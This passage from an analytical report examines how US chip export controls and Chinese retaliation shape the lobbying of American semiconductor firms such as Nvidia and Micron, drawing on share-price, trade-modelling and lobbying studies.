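Suppliers did not find replacement customers, at home or in friendly countries, in the three years after a listing. They also ended 50–75% more relationships with Chinese customers, even excluding the listed ones, and formed 60–68% fewer new relationships. The researchers suggest that firms feared their other customers might resell goods to the listed ones or be listed themselves. Chinese buyers turned to Chinese suppliers and to foreign ones that the controls did not cover, including ASML for a time.

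Almost all of this happened before Beijing's main countermeasures, which began in 2023. US suppliers therefore had a large financial reason to oppose controls even if China never retaliated. The share-price result could still partly reflect expected retaliation, because investors who expected it would have sold the same shares on the same days. The study also covers the listing of particular customers, which is narrower than the general chip rules that began in October 2022.

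Investors seem to fear Chinese measures too. Nvidia's shares fell about 2.5% on the day SAMR announced its antitrust case, about the same as the average supplier's loss when Washington listed a customer. The comparison is rough because Nvidia's figure covers a single day and isn't adjusted for the general movement of the market.

The US-China Business Council (USCBC) cited the New York estimate of a $130 billion loss when it asked BIS to re-examine its controls. Its members also complain about getting caught between the two governments. Export Compliance Daily's *More Companies Report Losing China Sales Due to Export Controls, Survey Shows* (2025) reported that many exporters' difficulties come from possible conflicts between US and Chinese law, such as over how much a Chinese customer may disclose when the US checks how it uses a product. In these cases, Chinese law adds to the burden of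 a US control without any official singling out a firm for punishment.

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, however, examined research spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries and found no substantial evidence that controls had held back their innovation. Companies affected by the October 2022 rules increased their research spending and patent filings more than the others did, perhaps because demand for AI chips was booming. This complicates the common lobbying argument that lost Chinese sales mean less research, but a company can still want the sales.

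*Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) uses a model to estimate who would gain if the United States and China stopped trading chips. US firms would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year. South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms would together gain about $62 billion, and mainland Chinese firms about $9 billion. If that is roughly right, American firms should worry first about allied competitors, as the equipment makers say. Huang's warning about Huawei depends on what happens in later years, when Chinese firms would have had time to expand.

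### Protection, subsidies and what a firm makes

Wanting Chinese sales doesn't explain why chip firms take different positions. Leung (2023), in *American Firm Response to U.S.-China Technological Competition*, argues that a firm's place in the industry matters. Washington was offering money for domestic factories, so firms that already had factories could benefit from competition with China, while firms that only design chips mostly stood to lose.

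Leung tested this on 145 financial reports that the 30 largest US chip companies filed in 2022 and 2023. He compared words by the contexts they appear in to measure how closely each company's discussion of China was associated with terms such as "risk" and "uncertainty". Firms that design and make their own chips wrote about China less pessimistically than the rest, and the gap was widest for manufacturers that had announced new American investment. Manufacturers also depended less on China, which supplied on average 26% of their revenue, compared with 48% for design-only firms. The two groups wrote about export controls in a similar tone.

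The theory fits Micron and Nvidia, since Micron has American factories and won a subsidy, while Nvidia designs chips and led the opposition to controls. But companies write financial reports for shareholders, and a firm that plays down its Chinese risks in them may still be asking Washington for relief. Leung's sample also ends around the time Beijing was reviewing Micron's products, so it provides little evidence of the effect of Chinese punishment.

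Some firms want limits on trade with China for their own reasons. Leung (2025) argues in *Firm Lobbying, Trade Rhetoric, and the Unraveling of the U.S.-China Free Trade*, a study of trade politics from 2001 to 2022, that these firms lobby legislators, who then justify restrictions to voters by pointing to harmful foreign actions. If so, Chinese retaliation could help supporters of controls as well as opponents. For example, a Chinese ban on gallium exports gives carmakers a reason to oppose escalation, but senators can also cite it as evidence that the US depends too much on China.

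### Washington's mood and access to the president

A company may also ask for whatever it thinks its own government will grant. Nvidia's disclosed lobbying spending rose from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, and its registered lobbyists from four to 34, CBS News reported. Three people familiar with the contacts said Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, was in regular touch with Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler. A former Commerce official said colleagues believed this outreach had moved the department's priority from national security towards Nvidia's success.

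These accounts are mostly anonymous and were published while Nvidia was in trouble. But they match the company's behaviour. Nvidia mostly designed chips to comply with the rules under Biden, then openly asked to sell a better chip under Trump, who treats licences as something to trade.

The scandal of November 2026 tested the same explanation with pressure from Washington instead of Beijing. Huang told senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Within weeks, Nvidia offered tracking and new compliance staff. Washington has more power over the company because it can stop Nvidia's sales everywhere outside the United States, while Beijing can stop only those in China.

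Access to the president doesn't explain every firm's requests. The equipment makers have no chief executive as close to Trump as Huang, and they made their requests under both administrations.

### Studies of retaliation and lobbying

Several writers have claimed that Beijing uses companies to influence their home governments. In testimony to Congress, the economist Derek Scissors said that coercing enough foreign firms in China "creates a political lobby" in their home countries. A 2020 Hoover Institution chapter describes growing Chinese pressure on foreign corporations "with the aim of influencing politics in their home countries".

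The careful statistical work on retaliation covers tariffs. In *Tariffs and politics*, Fetzer and Schwarz (2021) studied how China, the European Union and others responded to Trump's 2018 tariffs. They compared the political effect of the goods each chose to tax with that of simulated alternatives. If a government had ignored politics, its actual list should not have hit Trump's voters much harder than the alternatives. They found that retaliation was "carefully targeted to hurt Trump", and that China seemed to put great weight on political targeting. In a shorter account, they noted that China probably hurt its own economy by taxing farm goods of which the United States was a major supplier, while the EU did better at avoiding such damage.

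Retaliation had a modest political effect. Fetzer and Schwarz estimated in an earlier version of their paper that it stopped or diverted $2.55 billion of US exports a month. They found only "mild evidence" that, in the areas it hit, Trump's approval fell and Republican candidates did worse in the 2018 midterm elections.

The 2018 results make it plausible that Beijing chooses targets for their effect on American politics, but they don't show that it chose Nvidia or Micron that way. Unlike a soybean tariff, which hurts thousands of farmers who vote, a ban on H200s hurts one company with widely scattered shareholders. The magnet licences look more like the tariffs, because a magnet shortage can close a car plant and hurt voters in that congressional district.

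Research on lobbying usually starts from firms' business in China. For example, Zeng (2021), in *“Exit” vs. “Voice”*, tested whether US firms that buy inputs, sell or invest in China lobby more on China trade to protect their access. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to link firms' exposure to Chinese retaliation with their lobbying on chip rules. Claims about that link, including those here, rest on comparing a few cases.

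### Why it is hard to measure

Lobbying reports don't state a firm's position, and their quarterly totals can't show which event prompted the spending. CBS News says Nvidia's lobbying intensified after Washington tightened its controls in December 2024, but SAMR opened its antitrust case only a week after those controls. Keyword searches can also miss relevant reports. Leung noticed that Nvidia's report for the last quarter of 2022 misspelled "semiconductor", perhaps deliberately.

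Public statements may not give the speaker's own position. A former official of the Semiconductor Industry Association told CBS News that Nvidia had vetoed conciliatory lines such as "we recognize your national security concerns", and that other people grew frustrated because the group was "echoing" Nvidia. The association did not respond to CBS's request for comment. If the account is accurate, an association statement that appears to represent the whole industry may largely reflect one member's view.

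Surveys are not much more reliable. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* warns that its survey reached exporters through trade associations with a stake in the policy, so firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer.

Beijing's actions are even less well documented. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, said research on Chinese coercion was limited partly because China relied on informal measures. To test whether purchase guidance changed a firm's lobbying, a researcher needs to know when the guidance began, but often has only the date a newspaper reported it.

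Threats that work are the hardest to count, because when a government drops a planned control for fear of Beijing's response, Beijing has nothing to retaliate against. If Chinese warnings had stopped another three US controls during drafting, the count of controls that Beijing answered with mineral limits would still be three of seven. A hearing record of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China describes the same problem among companies, where the threat of retaliation "casts a very long shadow" and firms censor themselves even when no penalty is visible.

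Written comments to BIS offer the best chance of testing how far retaliation explains what firms ask for, because firms sign them and explain what they want. A researcher could record which comments mention Chinese retaliation and compare those filed on the October 2022 rule with those due on the remote-access rule by 19 January 2027. Comparing firms by their Chinese revenue and by whether Beijing had acted against them would help to separate fear of retaliation from the ordinary wish to sell. Few firms would count as punished, though, because Chinese authorities have opened cases against only about half a dozen US chip firms by name, compared with the 156 suppliers in the New York study.

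### Did Beijing move governments instead?

The concessions Beijing has won on chips suggest that it gets further by pressing Washington directly. The Affiliates Rule is the clearest case. The Semiconductor Industry Association submitted its comments on the rule on 29 October 2025. The next day, Trump and Xi agreed to the truce that suspended it, so BIS could hardly have weighed the industry's arguments by then.

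Leland Miller, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, told Kharon that Beijing believes "a much broader supply chain war" is an effective answer to American pressure. The president will hear about a magnet shortage even if no chipmaker complains, whereas a chipmaker has to persuade officials who suspect it of putting sales before security.

The American carmakers' associations had warned the administration before it reached the agreement that restored magnet shipments. Without such warnings, officials would have known that shipments had fallen but not how soon assembly lines would stop. Retaliation may therefore influence policy through firms even when none of them mentions chip controls.

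The H20 and H200 decisions are also evidence against the claim that governments acted on their own, because Nvidia had asked for both. Washington has also tightened controls while Beijing was in a position to retaliate, most recently with the remote-access rule. After the truce, Democratic senators urged Trump to reverse the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, according to Briefly's *Dem senators take umbrage with new China tech trade*, so a president who gives way to Beijing can expect opposition at home.

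Even so, China's restrictions on mineral exports are more likely to have changed US policy than its punishment of individual firms, because nobody can trace a US concession to those firms' complaints.

The Business Times opinion article *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* predicts that Congress will write tighter controls into law. If it does, firms could matter more. Carmakers that have so far asked only for magnets would then have a reason to tell Congress which chip control was holding them up.
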